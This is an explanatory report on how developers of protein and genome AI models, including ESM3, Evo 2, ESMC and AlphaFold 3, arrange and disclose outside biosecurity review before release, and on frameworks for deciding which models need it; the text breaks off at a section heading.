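# Consulting outside biosecurity experts before releasing protein and genome models

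## What an outside biosecurity review is and why developers seek one

A biological AI model is trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences. Before publishing a new model, some developers ask outside biosecurity specialists to judge how someone could misuse it and what to do about that. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, report that there are no binding requirements or standard frameworks, in universities or companies, for reducing the misuse of these models. Developers who want a review therefore have to work out for themselves what it should include.

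Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it can do. Protein models predict those shapes or design new ones. *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024), a comment to the US government from members of the protein-design consortium Rosetta Commons, describes four such models. AlphaFold2 takes an amino acid sequence and predicts its structure. RFdiffusion takes a design goal, such as the spot on a target that a new protein should bind, and returns a backbone, the bare outline of a protein. ProteinMPNN takes a backbone and proposes sequences likely to fold into it. ESM3 accepts sequence, structure and functional keywords together and can produce a protein that matches them.

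Genome models work on DNA. Evo 2, from the non-profit Arc Institute, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict the next word. It can estimate how much a given change to a sequence matters, and it can write new sequences.

The same abilities can be used for medicine and for harm. Curtis and colleagues give examples of medical skills that would be alarming in other hands: making cancer drugs that find and destroy particular human cells, stabilising viral proteins for vaccines, and modifying viruses so that they enter chosen tissues for gene therapy. Chatbot developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works poorly for protein and genome models, because an amino acid sequence doesn't show what the user intends and withholding structures defeats the purpose of a structure predictor.

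The size of the danger is uncertain. A protein design harms nobody until someone makes the protein, and making a novel biological agent takes money, laboratory skill and intent. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025), Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues gave examples of worrying abilities that such models might acquire, and counted only one that researchers had fully realised and validated. The risk of a given model therefore depends heavily on who might use it, with what equipment and why. Protein designers have no special knowledge of that, which is the clearest reason for them to seek outside review. Curtis and colleagues called an analysis of plausible attackers essential but beyond their own purview. In *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), the engineering-biology consortium EBRC likewise said that developers need security experts to tell them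 which threats to guard against.

### Why the moment before release matters

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run or alter the model. Under managed access, a developer lets only users who meet stated conditions run the model or obtain its weights. These users often run the model through an interface on the developer's servers. If the developer discovers a problem with a hosted model, it can block certain requests, inspect the logs or shut the service down.

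A developer that makes an open-weight release, publishing the model's weights for anyone to download, gives up all three options. Hanke and colleagues call the distribution irrevocable because the developer can't add a safeguard afterwards or watch for misuse. If a reviewer raises an objection a week after publication, the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

Safeguards that developers build in before release are also less secure in an open model. The usual safeguard is data exclusion, which means leaving selected sequences, such as those of viruses that infect humans, out of the training data. *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) tested data exclusion in Evo 2 and concluded that it is unlikely to be fully robust, because users can alter an open model after downloading it. Altering Evo 2 recovered only part of the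 ability that data exclusion had limited, and an existing specialised tool still did better at the same task. Even so, a reviewer of an open-weight model has to consider what it could do after users alter it, as well as what it does at release.

Developers cannot exclude data from a trained model without retraining it, so Hanke and colleagues want risk–benefit review to start before development. In December 2024, however, every evaluation that Curtis and colleagues knew of appeared to have begun after the main training run, and none had a threshold, set in advance, at which the developer would have to act.

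When developers withhold a model's weights, other scientists cannot fully check the published results or build on the model's internals. A small academic group may also lack the means to run an access system, in which case nobody else gets the model. Most respondents to a survey of the Rosetta Commons community did not believe the safety reasons that developers had given for restricting protein design tools, and some scientists suspected commercial motives. A reviewer with no stake in the product could reduce this distrust whether or not the weights are released, provided that readers can find out who the reviewer was and what they concluded.

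### Four arrangements behind the word "consulted"

In announcements, developers often use "consulted" or "engaged" for arrangements that differ in what the outside experts see and what record of their work is kept.

The lightest form of outside review is informal consultation. An expert hears a description of the model and offers an opinion, and the developer decides what to write down and what to act on. *Biosecurity Statements Repository* (Shiying. H and ptnhean, 2025), a collection of developers' biosecurity statements, quotes Google DeepMind as saying that it engaged more than 50 domain experts over AlphaFold 3. That figure gives a sense of the consultation's breadth but doesn't show what any one expert examined. Such conversations can reveal a threat that nobody on the team had thought of, but they cannot establish what the model does.

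A written review takes more work from both sides. The developer sends the expert documents, which might include a list of the training data, a draft paper and the developer's own test results. The expert returns a risk assessment, a judgement of what harm the model could add and how likely that harm is. The expert still depends on what the developer chose to send, but the review produces a dated memo, so someone can later compare its advice with what the developer released.

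In hands-on testing, the outsider runs the model, or has tests run on it, to produce their own evidence. This may be an evaluation, which measures what the model can do on a defined task, or red teaming, which means deliberately trying to get harmful output to find weaknesses. Chatbot developers have done more of this than developers of protein and genome models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that OpenAI measured its open-weight text model gpt-oss on four evaluations from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, both before and after deliberately maximising the model's biological ability. This doesn't show that SecureBio had access to the model, since a developer can run an outsider's test itself.

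Tests for biological AI models are new. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, October 2025) introduced an evaluation framework, arguing that nothing comparable to the chatbot tests existed for these models. Chatbot tests are not an adequate substitute. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a finding from the benchmark SPIKE-Bench that a chatbot's refusals were a poor guide to the risk scores of its protein sequences.

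Finally, a specialist may join the project as a co-author of the paper. Co-authors can have the deepest access of any reviewer, including a say over the training data before training starts, which is too early for a late reviewer to influence. But they also share the credit for the paper, which gives them a reason to want it published. A biosecurity scholar at another university who co-authors the paper is an outside reviewer because they don't work for the developer, but their approval is not an independent verdict.

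Reviewers with more access to a model tend to be less independent. The person who knows the model best may have the most to lose from a delay, while an outsider with no stake in the release may have seen only a slide deck. A developer can combine review arrangements, and a careful announcement would say which it used. Existing catalogues do not always distinguish them. For example, Shiying. H and ptnhean list both a standing advisory board and one-off interviews under "expert engagement".

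### The 2024 community commitments

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* is the closest thing protein designers have to a shared rule on review. This voluntary statement, dated 8 March 2024 and published under the name Responsible AI x Biodesign, grew out of a summit at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design on 25 October 2023. The ten people who prepared it included the protein scientists Jeffrey Gray, who directs Rosetta Commons, and Alexander Rives, whose team built ESM3. Others worked in biosecurity policy and funding, such as Andrew Hebbeler of the epidemic-preparedness coalition CEPI and Claire Qureshi of the funder Sentinel Bio.

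Researchers who actively develop AI for protein structure or design may sign, and anyone else can join a separate list of supporters. GeekWire (2024) reported more than 100 signatures at the launch. By 24 April 2025, 186 people had signed, including the Nobel laureates David Baker and Frances Arnold, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who work on the Evo models. Signatures are personal and do not commit any institution. No Google DeepMind researchers signed early on, but two are on the 2025 list.

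The signatories accept a duty to assess and mitigate risks before they share software widely. They write that these assessments should be "grounded in evaluations by scientific experts with relevant domain knowledge". Those experts have to judge whether releasing the model, its weights, its training data or its methods would introduce identifiable risks beyond those that already exist, given the protections already in place.

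Three of the ten numbered commitments that follow relate to review. In the fifth, signatories promise to evaluate their software continuously and to seek to identify and mitigate all meaningful risks. Suggested steps include testing before release, resolving any problems the tests reveal, and limiting release where a meaningful risk remains. In the sixth, signatories promise to help improve evaluation methods, for instance by engaging experts from other fields. In the seventh, they promise to review the field's capabilities and risks at regular, secure meetings.

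The drafters were just as concerned to protect open science. Openness is their starting point for any release decision, and they warn against overstating risks as an excuse to restrict it. They also want red teaming done carefully enough to avoid "creating roadmaps for misuse", a concern about information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published.

The text does not require an outside expert. The sentence about scientific experts appears in the guiding principles but not in the fifth commitment, and a laboratory could satisfy it by consulting a virologist on its own staff. The drafters also did not specify what an expert should see, how long the expert should have, who decides that a risk is "meaningful", or what happens when the expert and the developer disagree. Signatories are to carry out the commitments in whatever way is appropriate for them,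 and the organisers told GeekWire that they did not intend to enforce them. The loose wording probably made it easier to collect signatures from many countries and kinds of laboratory, but it also means that either a phone call or three months of testing can count as keeping the promise.

The tenth commitment provides for revisions, but there is no sign of one. The copy with signatures updated to April 2025 still has the original date and has no note of an amendment, and Hanke and colleagues, who consulted the site in March 2026, cite it as the 2024 statement. A workshop followed in Washington on 10 January 2025. According to Rosetta Commons (2025), it brought together software developers and biosecurity policy specialists to work on putting the commitments into practice.

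Its recommendations appeared that June in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop* (Rivera, Hanke and colleagues, 2025). They cover screening DNA orders, assessing risks and benefits, and lasting forums for scientists and policy specialists. On review, the passage that Hanke and colleagues quote calls for an "interdisciplinary effort to develop pre- and post-development review processes". This recommendation came from people close to the initiative, fifteen months after the signatories had promised to assess their models.

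### How rare documented assessment is

The broadest count of what developers do is in *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (Atanasov, Zanichelli and Denain, 2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Sentinel Bio, the funder whose staff helped draft the 2024 commitments, commissioned the analysis. Of the 1,196 models in the database, about 30 (2.5%) had a documented risk assessment before release, and about 28 (2.3%) had a reported risk-related evaluation. Some had both, and 3% had at least one.

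Even these figures overstate how often protein and genome models are checked. The database also includes frontier chatbots, the most advanced general-purpose text models, for which such checks are now standard. Chatbots account for 60% of the models with assessments and 68% of those with evaluations, which leaves roughly 12 assessments and 9 evaluations for all other models. Those other models include Evo 2, but also Google's AI Co-Scientist, which is a research assistant, not a protein model.

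To build the database, the team searched three scholarly indexes for papers on biological AI released since about September 2024 and got roughly 34,000 results. One language model screened titles and abstracts, a second pass screened full texts, and another language model then extracted details such as training data, availability and safeguards. Researchers annotated 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry in which the software had found a safeguard. This guards well against crediting models with safeguards they lack, but less well against omissions, because researchers would not have checked for safeguards that the software missed in the other 1,124 entries.

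A paper-based count also misses reviews that developers never wrote up and models that companies keep in-house, so it is probably too low. Still, other evidence also suggests that reviews are uncommon. When Curtis and colleagues asked the Rosetta Commons community how they had evaluated biosecurity in their work, some respondents described checking individual proteins for toxicity or similar properties, but none described assessing a model. Many of them may have only used such tools and had no model of their own to assess.

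Hanke and colleagues note that most biological AI models to date pose no substantial risk. A small program that predicts how well a drug candidate dissolves, for example, does not need a biosecurity review, so the 2.5% is not a compliance rate. A compliance rate would be the share of models warranting an assessment that received one, which Epoch AI did not attempt to calculate.

Epoch AI's database contains less information about outside involvement than its definitions suggest. It counts consultation with biosecurity experts as a form of risk assessment, but it also counts formal analysis by the developer's own staff, and no field separates the two. For evaluations, Epoch AI instructs the language model that extracts the data to mark each one as internal, external, both or unspecified. The published analysis does not report how many evaluations fall into each category, and Epoch AI has redacted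 the safeguard data from the public version, though researchers with a legitimate interest may request it.

The categories also don't correspond to the four arrangements. A paper reporting that external experts "evaluated the model's misuse potential" counts as an evaluation even if the experts only read documents, while a paper that mentions only that the team consulted on biosecurity isn't counted at all. The public data therefore don't show how many of the roughly 30 assessments involved an outsider. Pannu and colleagues looked for published third-party biosecurity assessments of models trained on biological sequences or structures and had found none by 2025.

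## What four releases disclose about their reviewers

Without published third-party assessments, outsiders have to rely on what developers wrote about their own reviewers. Four releases have a fuller record than most: ESM3 from the start-up EvolutionaryScale (2024), Evo 2 from the Arc Institute (2025), ESMC and ESMFold2 from the non-profit research organisation Biohub (2026), and AlphaFold 3 from Google DeepMind (2024), which shows how a large laboratory handled the same task. For each release, a reader needs to know whom the developer consulted and when, what the reviewers saw and for how long, whether they could delay or stop the release, and what anyone published about their conclusions.

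### ESM3: unanimous approval from unnamed experts

EvolutionaryScale's launch post, *ESM3*, included a framework for responsible development. The company promised to communicate the benefits and risks of its research, evaluate each model's risks before public deployment, adopt safeguards, and keep people in government, policy and civil society informed. It also arranged an outside review of the version of ESM3 that it planned to give away, though this was not among its promises.

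ESM3 comes in three sizes. Academic researchers can download the smallest, ESM3-open, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). According to *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026), the versions with 7 billion and 98 billion parameters stay on the company's servers, and users reach them through an interface that includes safety filtering. The largest model took about 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, roughly 400 times as many as a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained for as many steps as ESM3-open. The gap in performance is much smaller, with the largest model scoring 0.88 out of 1 on a standard test of structure prediction and ESM3-open scoring 0.80.

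The company's statements about the review concern only ESM3-open. The preprint *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) states in a note on model availability that a "committee of technical experts" found that the benefits of release "greatly outweighed any potential risks". The acknowledgements thank these experts without naming them, and also thank experts who commented on the company's general approach to responsible development. The supplement to the version published in *Science* gives the most detail. It describes the reviewers as "experts from the scientific community" and reports that the company gave them access to ESM3-open and a detailed technical report on its own risk evaluations, and that their feedback was unanimous.

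Few developers disclose this much. Reviewers who have both a model and the developer's test results can check the results against the model. But the company doesn't report whether any reviewer ran the model, how long they had it, or how many reviewers there were. The number matters because unanimity among three people is much weaker evidence than unanimity among thirty. "Technical experts" could mean protein engineers with no background in biosecurity. It is also unclear whether the reviewers deliberated together or each sent the company a separate opinion.

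The reviewers received a trained model and a report on finished tests, so it was too late for them to influence the training data. The preprint credits nine authors with work on the open model and responsible development, and all nine were employees. Because every reviewer approved, nobody outside the company knows how it would have responded to an objection.

The supplement gives much more detail about the safeguards. EvolutionaryScale compiled one list of viral proteins and another of proteins from organisms on the US government's register of controlled pathogens and toxins, then removed 10.6 million matching sequences from the training data. ESM3 users can describe the protein they want with keywords. The company deleted 9,462 of the 68,103 keywords, about 14%, because they were associated with viruses or toxins.

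To measure the effect of the data exclusion, the developers trained a comparison model with the same amount of computing but no filter. They used both models to predict how single mutations affect a protein, and compared the predictions with 217 published sets of laboratory measurements. On the 28 sets for viral proteins, the average correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.28 without the filter and 0.17 with it. A generic table of amino acid substitutions, with no information about any particular protein family, does about as well as the filtered model. On the other 189 sets, the filter made almost no difference (0.46 against 0.45). It also made little difference to how well the model predicted the structures of viral proteins (0.60 without the filter and 0.56 with it).

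A reviewer could find reasons in these results both to approve and to ask for more. Even the unfiltered model did worse on viral mutations than EVMutation, an older statistical method that was already public, so the release added little on this task. But the structure scores show that data exclusion left one virus-related ability nearly intact. The supplement reports no test of ESM3-open after further training, and if a reviewer raised this, the company did not publish the exchange.

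Qureshi and colleagues, who had no part in the review, were less reassured by the same open model. They compared its abilities with the seven steps of a hypothetical biological attack and judged that it could make four of them easier. They call this judgement subjective and based it on published accounts of the model instead of experiments, so it doesn't refute the committee's. But readers can't weigh the two opinions against each other because the committee hasn't published its reasoning.

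The law did not require EvolutionaryScale to say more. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the EU AI Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, mainly because the criteria in the European Commission's guidelines are that a model can generate language and took more than 10²³ operations to train. They write that even the smallest ESM3 exceeds the computing threshold, but the figure they give is the one the supplement's table lists for the 98-billion-parameter model. According to that table, the open version is below the threshold, so it meets neither criterion.

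### Evo 2: experts who joined the author list

After the Arc Institute released its first genome model, Evo 1, a group of policy and health researchers led by Doni Bloomfield published a critique in *Science* in 2024. The Evo 2 preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues), cites the group's concern that many kinds of people might use an open model in ways its makers did not expect, leading to accidents or misuse. Brixi and colleagues write that they "collaborated with these multidisciplinary experts" on data exclusion, safety and security evaluations, and tests for bias between human populations. They present this work as consistent with the 2024 community commitments.

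The preprint's safety passage doesn't name the experts, but the author lists identify some of them. Jaspreet Pannu, Madelena Ng and Tina Hernandez-Boussard all signed the critique and co-authored the Evo 2 paper. Ng and Hernandez-Boussard had also co-authored the Evo 1 paper, so only Pannu was new to the project. It is unclear whether the critique's other authors took part.

Two of the three reviewers had helped write the paper that the critique was partly about. Someone who read only the safety passage would probably take all three for independent critics invited by Arc. All three gave Stanford as their affiliation, and Brian Hie, one of the two corresponding authors, works there too. The three were outside reviewers because they were not Arc employees, but they were not independent.

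The experts' influence is hard to judge because the safety passage doesn't identify anything they added, changed or argued against. Brixi and colleagues list data exclusion among the subjects of the collaboration, but Evo 1's training data had already left out the same viruses, those that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans).

The preprint reports three tests of the exclusion. The team first measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the next letter of a sequence badly, and found it was high on the genomes of the excluded viruses. They then compared Evo 2's scores for mutated proteins from human viruses with laboratory measurements and found no correlation. Finally, they red-teamed the model by trying to make it produce proteins of human viruses, and its output was effectively random. None of EvolutionaryScale's published tests involved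 trying to get harmful output. The team also checked whether Evo 2 interprets human genetic variants equally well for people of different ancestries, and found comparable results.

Brixi and colleagues call this one of the most comprehensive efforts of its kind, while noting that few others exist. All three safety tests concern viruses and cover the model as Arc released it. The team warned that further training for a specific task might circumvent the exclusion. Outsiders examined this possibility only after the release, in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* and in the work of Black and colleagues.

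In February 2025, Arc published the weights of models with 7 billion and 40 billion parameters, along with the training code and data. *Nature* published the paper about a year later. By then people had downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so nothing the journal's referees asked for could have affected the release. ESM3 was also released before publication, with open weights in 2024 and a paper in *Science* in January 2025. Journal peer review therefore can't replace review before release for open models like these.

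Arc restated its safety case on the day of the *Nature* publication, in a post titled *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026). Its main claims, which match the preprint's, are that the team excluded eukaryotic viruses, that this weakened the model's performance on human viruses, and that red teaming produced effectively random proteins. The post adds that any bacteriophage (a virus that infects only bacteria) designed with Evo 2 would be highly unlikely to harm human cells, and that more capable models will need further safety work.

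The post leaves out the collaboration with experts who had raised concerns, which the preprint's safety passage mentions. It also leaves out that passage's warning about further training, even though it describes further training as the way the team got Evo 2 to design working bacteriophages. An announcement is shorter than a paper, so these omissions need not mean that Arc changed its mind, and Pannu, Ng and Hernandez-Boussard are all still on the *Nature* author list. But someone who relied on the post would not learn that outside specialists had been involved in the safety work.

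### ESMC and ESMFold2: an in-house safety team

The ESM models later moved to Biohub, which thanks the former EvolutionaryScale team for contributing to the newest ones. On 27 May 2026, Biohub (2026) announced ESMC, which learns patterns from protein sequences; ESMFold2, a structure predictor built on ESMC; and ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins. It published the weights of ESMC and ESMFold2 under a permissive licence.

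Biohub's fullest public safety statement outside the paper is in its code repository, *A world model of protein biology*. Biohub has set up a safety team to assess the benefits and risks of its models before release and to develop safeguards where necessary. The team considers accidents and deliberate misuse, and compares each model with similar open tools. It assessed every component of the release, including a system for designing proteins that bind to chosen targets, tools for interpreting ESMC's internal workings, and the atlas. This is broader than EvolutionaryScale's reported outside review in 2024, which covered one model.

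Biohub mentions outsiders in only one sentence of the statement, where it writes that it keeps in touch with other scientists, interested parties and "domain experts" to promote both innovation and responsible practice. This describes the organisation's general habits, and Biohub doesn't claim there that any of these experts examined ESMC or ESMFold2 before release.

An in-house team can follow a model from the first choice of data, see everything, and build up experience from one release to the next. But its members work for the organisation that wants to publish, and the public has only that organisation's account of how freely they can object. In 2024 EvolutionaryScale could at least report that outsiders had access to the model and agreed with its decision, but Biohub's repository contains no equivalent claim.

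The safety team also ran tests, which the model card for Biohub's largest ESMC model, *ESMC 6B*, describes as evaluations of "capability uplift for specific misuse-relevant functional tasks". They measured whether the model makes particular steps towards harm easier. The repository and model cards don't name a task, a score or a threshold that would have stopped the release. Biohub refers readers to the appendix of its preprint, *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology* (Candido, Hayes and colleagues, 2026), for those details. The preprint lists a Jassi Pannu as an author, very probably the Jaspreet Pannu of the Evo 2 paper, but the repository and cards don't give this author's employer or role.

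The safeguards Biohub describes in these documents apply to its hosted platform, which detects and restricts keywords and sequences linked to controlled pathogens and toxins. Researchers with a legitimate need can ask for wider access. These restrictions don't cover downloaded copies, and neither the repository nor the model cards mention excluding data, as EvolutionaryScale did for ESM3-open. Biohub's model card for its structure predictor, *ESMFold2*, says only that the risk assessment informed the decision to release the weights. The case for releasing them therefore depends on the assessment, so the lack of any results from it in the card is a more serious gap than it would be for a hosted model.

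### AlphaFold 3: many experts and an internal council

On the day it announced AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind published *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3*, a seven-page explanation by Griffin, Howard and colleagues. It is the longest of the four accounts and the clearest about how the developer organised its process.

Google DeepMind's Responsible Development and Innovation team worked with the AlphaFold researchers and external experts on an ethics and safety assessment, which listed possible harms and benefits and considered how likely and how large each was. The company's internal Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed the assessment and gave further feedback on the release. Griffin and colleagues don't say who sits on the council, what its feedback changed or whether it could have stopped the launch.

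They do say that the company consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from DNA synthesis to virology and national security. That number covers the whole development of AlphaFold, including the early days of the project, when Google DeepMind began looking at biosecurity in 2020. The repository of developers' statements attributes the figure to AlphaFold 3 alone, which overstates what is known, because some of the experts may have given their views years before AlphaFold 3 existed. Griffin and colleagues say the purpose was to learn the experts' views on potential benefits and risks, and do not mention giving any of them access to the model, so by their account the process was a broad informal consultation.

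The company concluded that AlphaFold 3 "does not lead to a material uplift in risk" compared with other readily available structure predictors. One reason was that the model predicts the structures of molecules and how they interact, which Griffin and colleagues distinguished from designing new proteins, the source of most concern about biological AI models. They also compared AlphaFold 3 with existing resources, including the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that already contains structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens. They knew of no credible report of anyone using, or trying to use, a protein-design model to cause harm.

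The distinction between predicting and designing looks weaker now than it did in 2024. Biohub reports that ESMFold2, also a structure predictor, can be run in reverse to design new binding proteins, and laboratory tests reportedly confirmed many of the designs. A reviewer who accepted in 2024 that a structure predictor is not a design tool would need to reconsider.

Comparing a model with what is already available has a further weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. ESMFold2 matches or exceeds AlphaFold 3 on several benchmarks and has open weights, so a future developer can cite it as part of that baseline. Ten models could each add no material risk over the one before, yet together increase risk substantially. An assessment of one release at a time would not catch this, whoever carried it out.

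Google DeepMind had more room for error than the other three developers because it launched AlphaFold 3 as a hosted model, through a free web service called AlphaFold Server. A light consultation is easier to defend for a model the developer controls than for one anybody can download. To test screening methods for more powerful models, the company blocked a small number of viral protein sequences on the server and invited comments from biosecurity specialists.

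### Smaller developers, and a fuller example from chatbot testing

There appears to be no well-documented outside review of a protein or genome model from a smaller group in 2025 or 2026. The closest example is a self-assessment in *Protein Set Transformer*, a 2025 paper on a model trained on viral genomes. Its authors judged the biosecurity risk to be low because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans and only 1% infect mammals, and because they trained the model without regard to the viruses' hosts. Other researchers can check those numbers and dispute the inference, which they can't do with the verdict on ESM3-open. A university group could write such a passage with little effort, and it would give an outside reviewer a starting point.

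Reviewers of chatbots sometimes disclose much more. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation whose tests OpenAI used for gpt-oss, published its own report on a language model it had tested before release. SecureBio had access from 2 to 9 April 2026, with the model's filter on biological content switched off. The model outscored every human expert on tests of biological knowledge, but the results were less conclusive on longer practical tasks, one of which involved designing proteins with specialised AI tools. No statement about the four biological releases includes all of these details about who did the testing, for how long, under what conditions and with what result.

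### The four records side by side

In the table below, "undisclosed" means that the developer left the point out of its main safety statements. For ESM3, those statements are the launch post, the preprint's notes on the review, and the supplement; for Evo 2, they are the preprint's safety discussion and Arc's 2026 post; and for AlphaFold 3, it is the biosecurity paper. The Biohub column has a separate label, "not in repository or cards", because Biohub puts the details of its tests in its preprint's appendix.

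| | ESM3-open | Evo 2 | ESMC and ESMFold2 | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form of release | Open weights for academic research | Open weights, code and training data | Open weights; restrictions on the hosted platform | Hosted server at launch |
| Who assessed the model or advised on it | "Experts from the scientific community"; names and fields **undisclosed** | Pannu, Ng and Hernandez-Boussard, identifiable from author lists; any others **undisclosed** | In-house safety team; any outside reviewers **not in repository or cards** | Internal teams and council, with external experts; names **undisclosed** |
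| Number of outsiders | **Undisclosed** | At least three, all co-authors; total **undisclosed** | **Not in repository or cards** | More than 50 over AlphaFold's whole development; number for AlphaFold 3 **undisclosed** |
| Stage | After training, before release | Included work on data exclusion; dates **undisclosed** | In-house assessment before release; any outside role **not in repository or cards** | During development; dates **undisclosed** |
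| What outsiders saw | The model and a technical report on the company's tests | **Undisclosed** | **Not in repository or cards** | **Undisclosed** |
| How long they had | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** | **Not in repository or cards** | **Undisclosed** |
| Power to delay or stop release | **Undisclosed** | **Undisclosed** | **Not in repository or cards** | **Undisclosed**, for the experts and for the internal council |
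| Developer's test results | Published, with scores | Published | **Not in repository or cards**; Biohub refers readers to the appendix | **Undisclosed**; the paper describes comparisons without scores |
| Outsiders' own conclusions | Company's summary of a unanimous verdict; reasoning **undisclosed** | No statement separate from the paper they co-authored | **Not in repository or cards** | Individual views **undisclosed**; the company published its own conclusion |

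## Deciding which models need outside review and what to ask

The developers of those four releases had safety staff, outside contacts or both. A university group with one model and no contacts first has to decide whether to ask anyone. Most biological AI models pose little risk and few specialists can review the rest, so groups that ask for help with every model waste those specialists' time. Three published methods can help with this decision. They were mostly designed for other purposes, such as determining who may download a model, so the group has to set its own threshold for outside review.

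### Four risk levels

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). The framework gives each model one of four risk levels and sets an access rule for each level. Carter and Butchello think a full assessment with biosecurity experts is more accurate, but they offer the levels as a substitute for the many developers who have neither the experts nor the money for one.

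A developer starts by finding which of eight categories the model belongs to, such as protein engineering or immune system modelling. Each category has a short list of misuse scenarios. For protein engineering, one is making a known toxin more harmful. The developer rates how much the model could help someone carry out any of these scenarios. The rating can rise if the model learned from new laboratory data instead of public data, can produce working designs very unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Laboratory proof that the novel designs work can raise it further.

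| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of varied proteins or genomes, not validated in the laboratory | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
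| 4, high | Trained on genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | Identifiable, legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Identifiable, legitimate users with a reason for access |

The gene-therapy model at level 3 is narrow and probably wouldn't work on other viruses, yet it ranks above a general model trained on data from much of life. A laboratory that sees such a model only as a medical tool may be surprised by its level and would benefit from an outside opinion.

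When it was released, Evo 2 looked much like the level 2 example. Under the NTI scheme, Arc would have checked something like an institutional email address before letting people download the weights. Evo 2 has since helped to design working bacteriophages, and laboratory evidence of that kind can raise a model's level. A model can therefore move up a level after release, when its developer can no longer restrict it.

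The levels have no numerical boundaries, so two careful people could place the same model differently. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes its own tiers as a heuristic, not a validated scoring system. It rates protein design as a moderate risk in general but a leading concern when the user also has access to synthesis. A reasonable rule for a small group is to seek outside review for any model it can't confidently place below level 3.

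### The Global Risk Index

NTI adapted its categories and misuse scenarios from the Global Risk Index for AI-Enabled Biological Tools, which the research institute RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. So if both methods give a model the same rating, that is weaker confirmation than it appears.

*Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the index's six steps. The team defined the eight categories, searched for tools, found 1,131, and narrowed these to 57 of the most advanced. It then described the whole field, including when the tools came out and where their developers were. Finally, it assessed each of the 57 for misuse-relevant capabilities and for maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score.

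RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools Red, meaning high concern, and 15 Amber, meaning they should get case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 needed no immediate action. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that 61.5% of the tools with high misuse potential were fully open source, which is eight of the 13.

Red tools make up 23% of the 57 assessed, but the team chose those 57 from the leading edge of the field and for variety, so they aren't a representative sample of biological AI models. If none of the other tools deserved a Red rating, Red tools would be about 1% of everything the search found. The true share is probably between 1% and 23%.

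*AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, by Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues, notes that the index doesn't disclose which tools it assessed, so a developer can't look up its own model or a closely related one. A small group can still score its own model on availability as well as capability, as the index does. If the group hasn't yet decided how to release the model, it should score it twice, once as a hosted service and once with open weights. If only the open version raises concern, the group can ask a reviewer specifically about releasing the weights.

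RAND also plans an online calculator where developers would enter a model's characteristics and release plans and get a risk rating with suggested safeguards. RAND says the result will not be a safety certificate.

### Lists of dangerous capabilities

Pannu and colleagues take the categories of laboratory research that scientists and US officials already treat as risky, and for each one they describe something an AI model might do that would have the same effect. A developer would then choose a test suited to the type of model, compare the result with a threshold set in advance, and take the action it had tied to that threshold. Pannu and colleagues would test first for abilities that could help cause a pandemic in people, or a comparable outbreak in animals or plants, because a toxin or a non-transmissible pathogen would do less damage.

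They argue against sorting models by which pathogens the models deal with, because biologists increasingly move parts of one organism into another, and a list of pathogens can't cover all the results in advance. Lists do give clear rules and remain useful for controlling access to the organisms themselves. Developers who rely on data exclusion often use such lists to choose what to remove, but removing every listed organism doesn't establish what the resulting model can do. ESM3-open, for example, kept nearly all of its ability to predict the structures of viral proteins after data exclusion.

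Several of these researchers work at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which made a similar proposal to the US government in December 2024. Its *Response to AISI's RFI on Safety Considerations* (2024) gives examples that specialists from several fields had agreed on, including designing virus subtypes that evade immunity and adapting animal pathogens to humans. Another example, using pathogen genomes to model how diseases spread, is also routine work in public health, so a group that applied the list literally would send some ordinary epidemiology to reviewers.

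The center recommends closer scrutiny for a model if its developer claims a capability of concern, it was trained on highly sensitive biological data, or its training took more than 10²³ operations. Reviewers can begin by reading documents, without testing any model's output, to identify which models need an evaluation.

The condition about data is the easiest for a small group to apply, because the group knows what it plans to train on before it starts but may not know what the model can do until training is finished. Data on what pathogen proteins do, not just their sequences, deserve the most attention, because Pannu and colleagues identify a shortage of such data as a barrier to more capable models. Carter and Butchello make a similar point about new experimental data.

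### Training compute as a trigger

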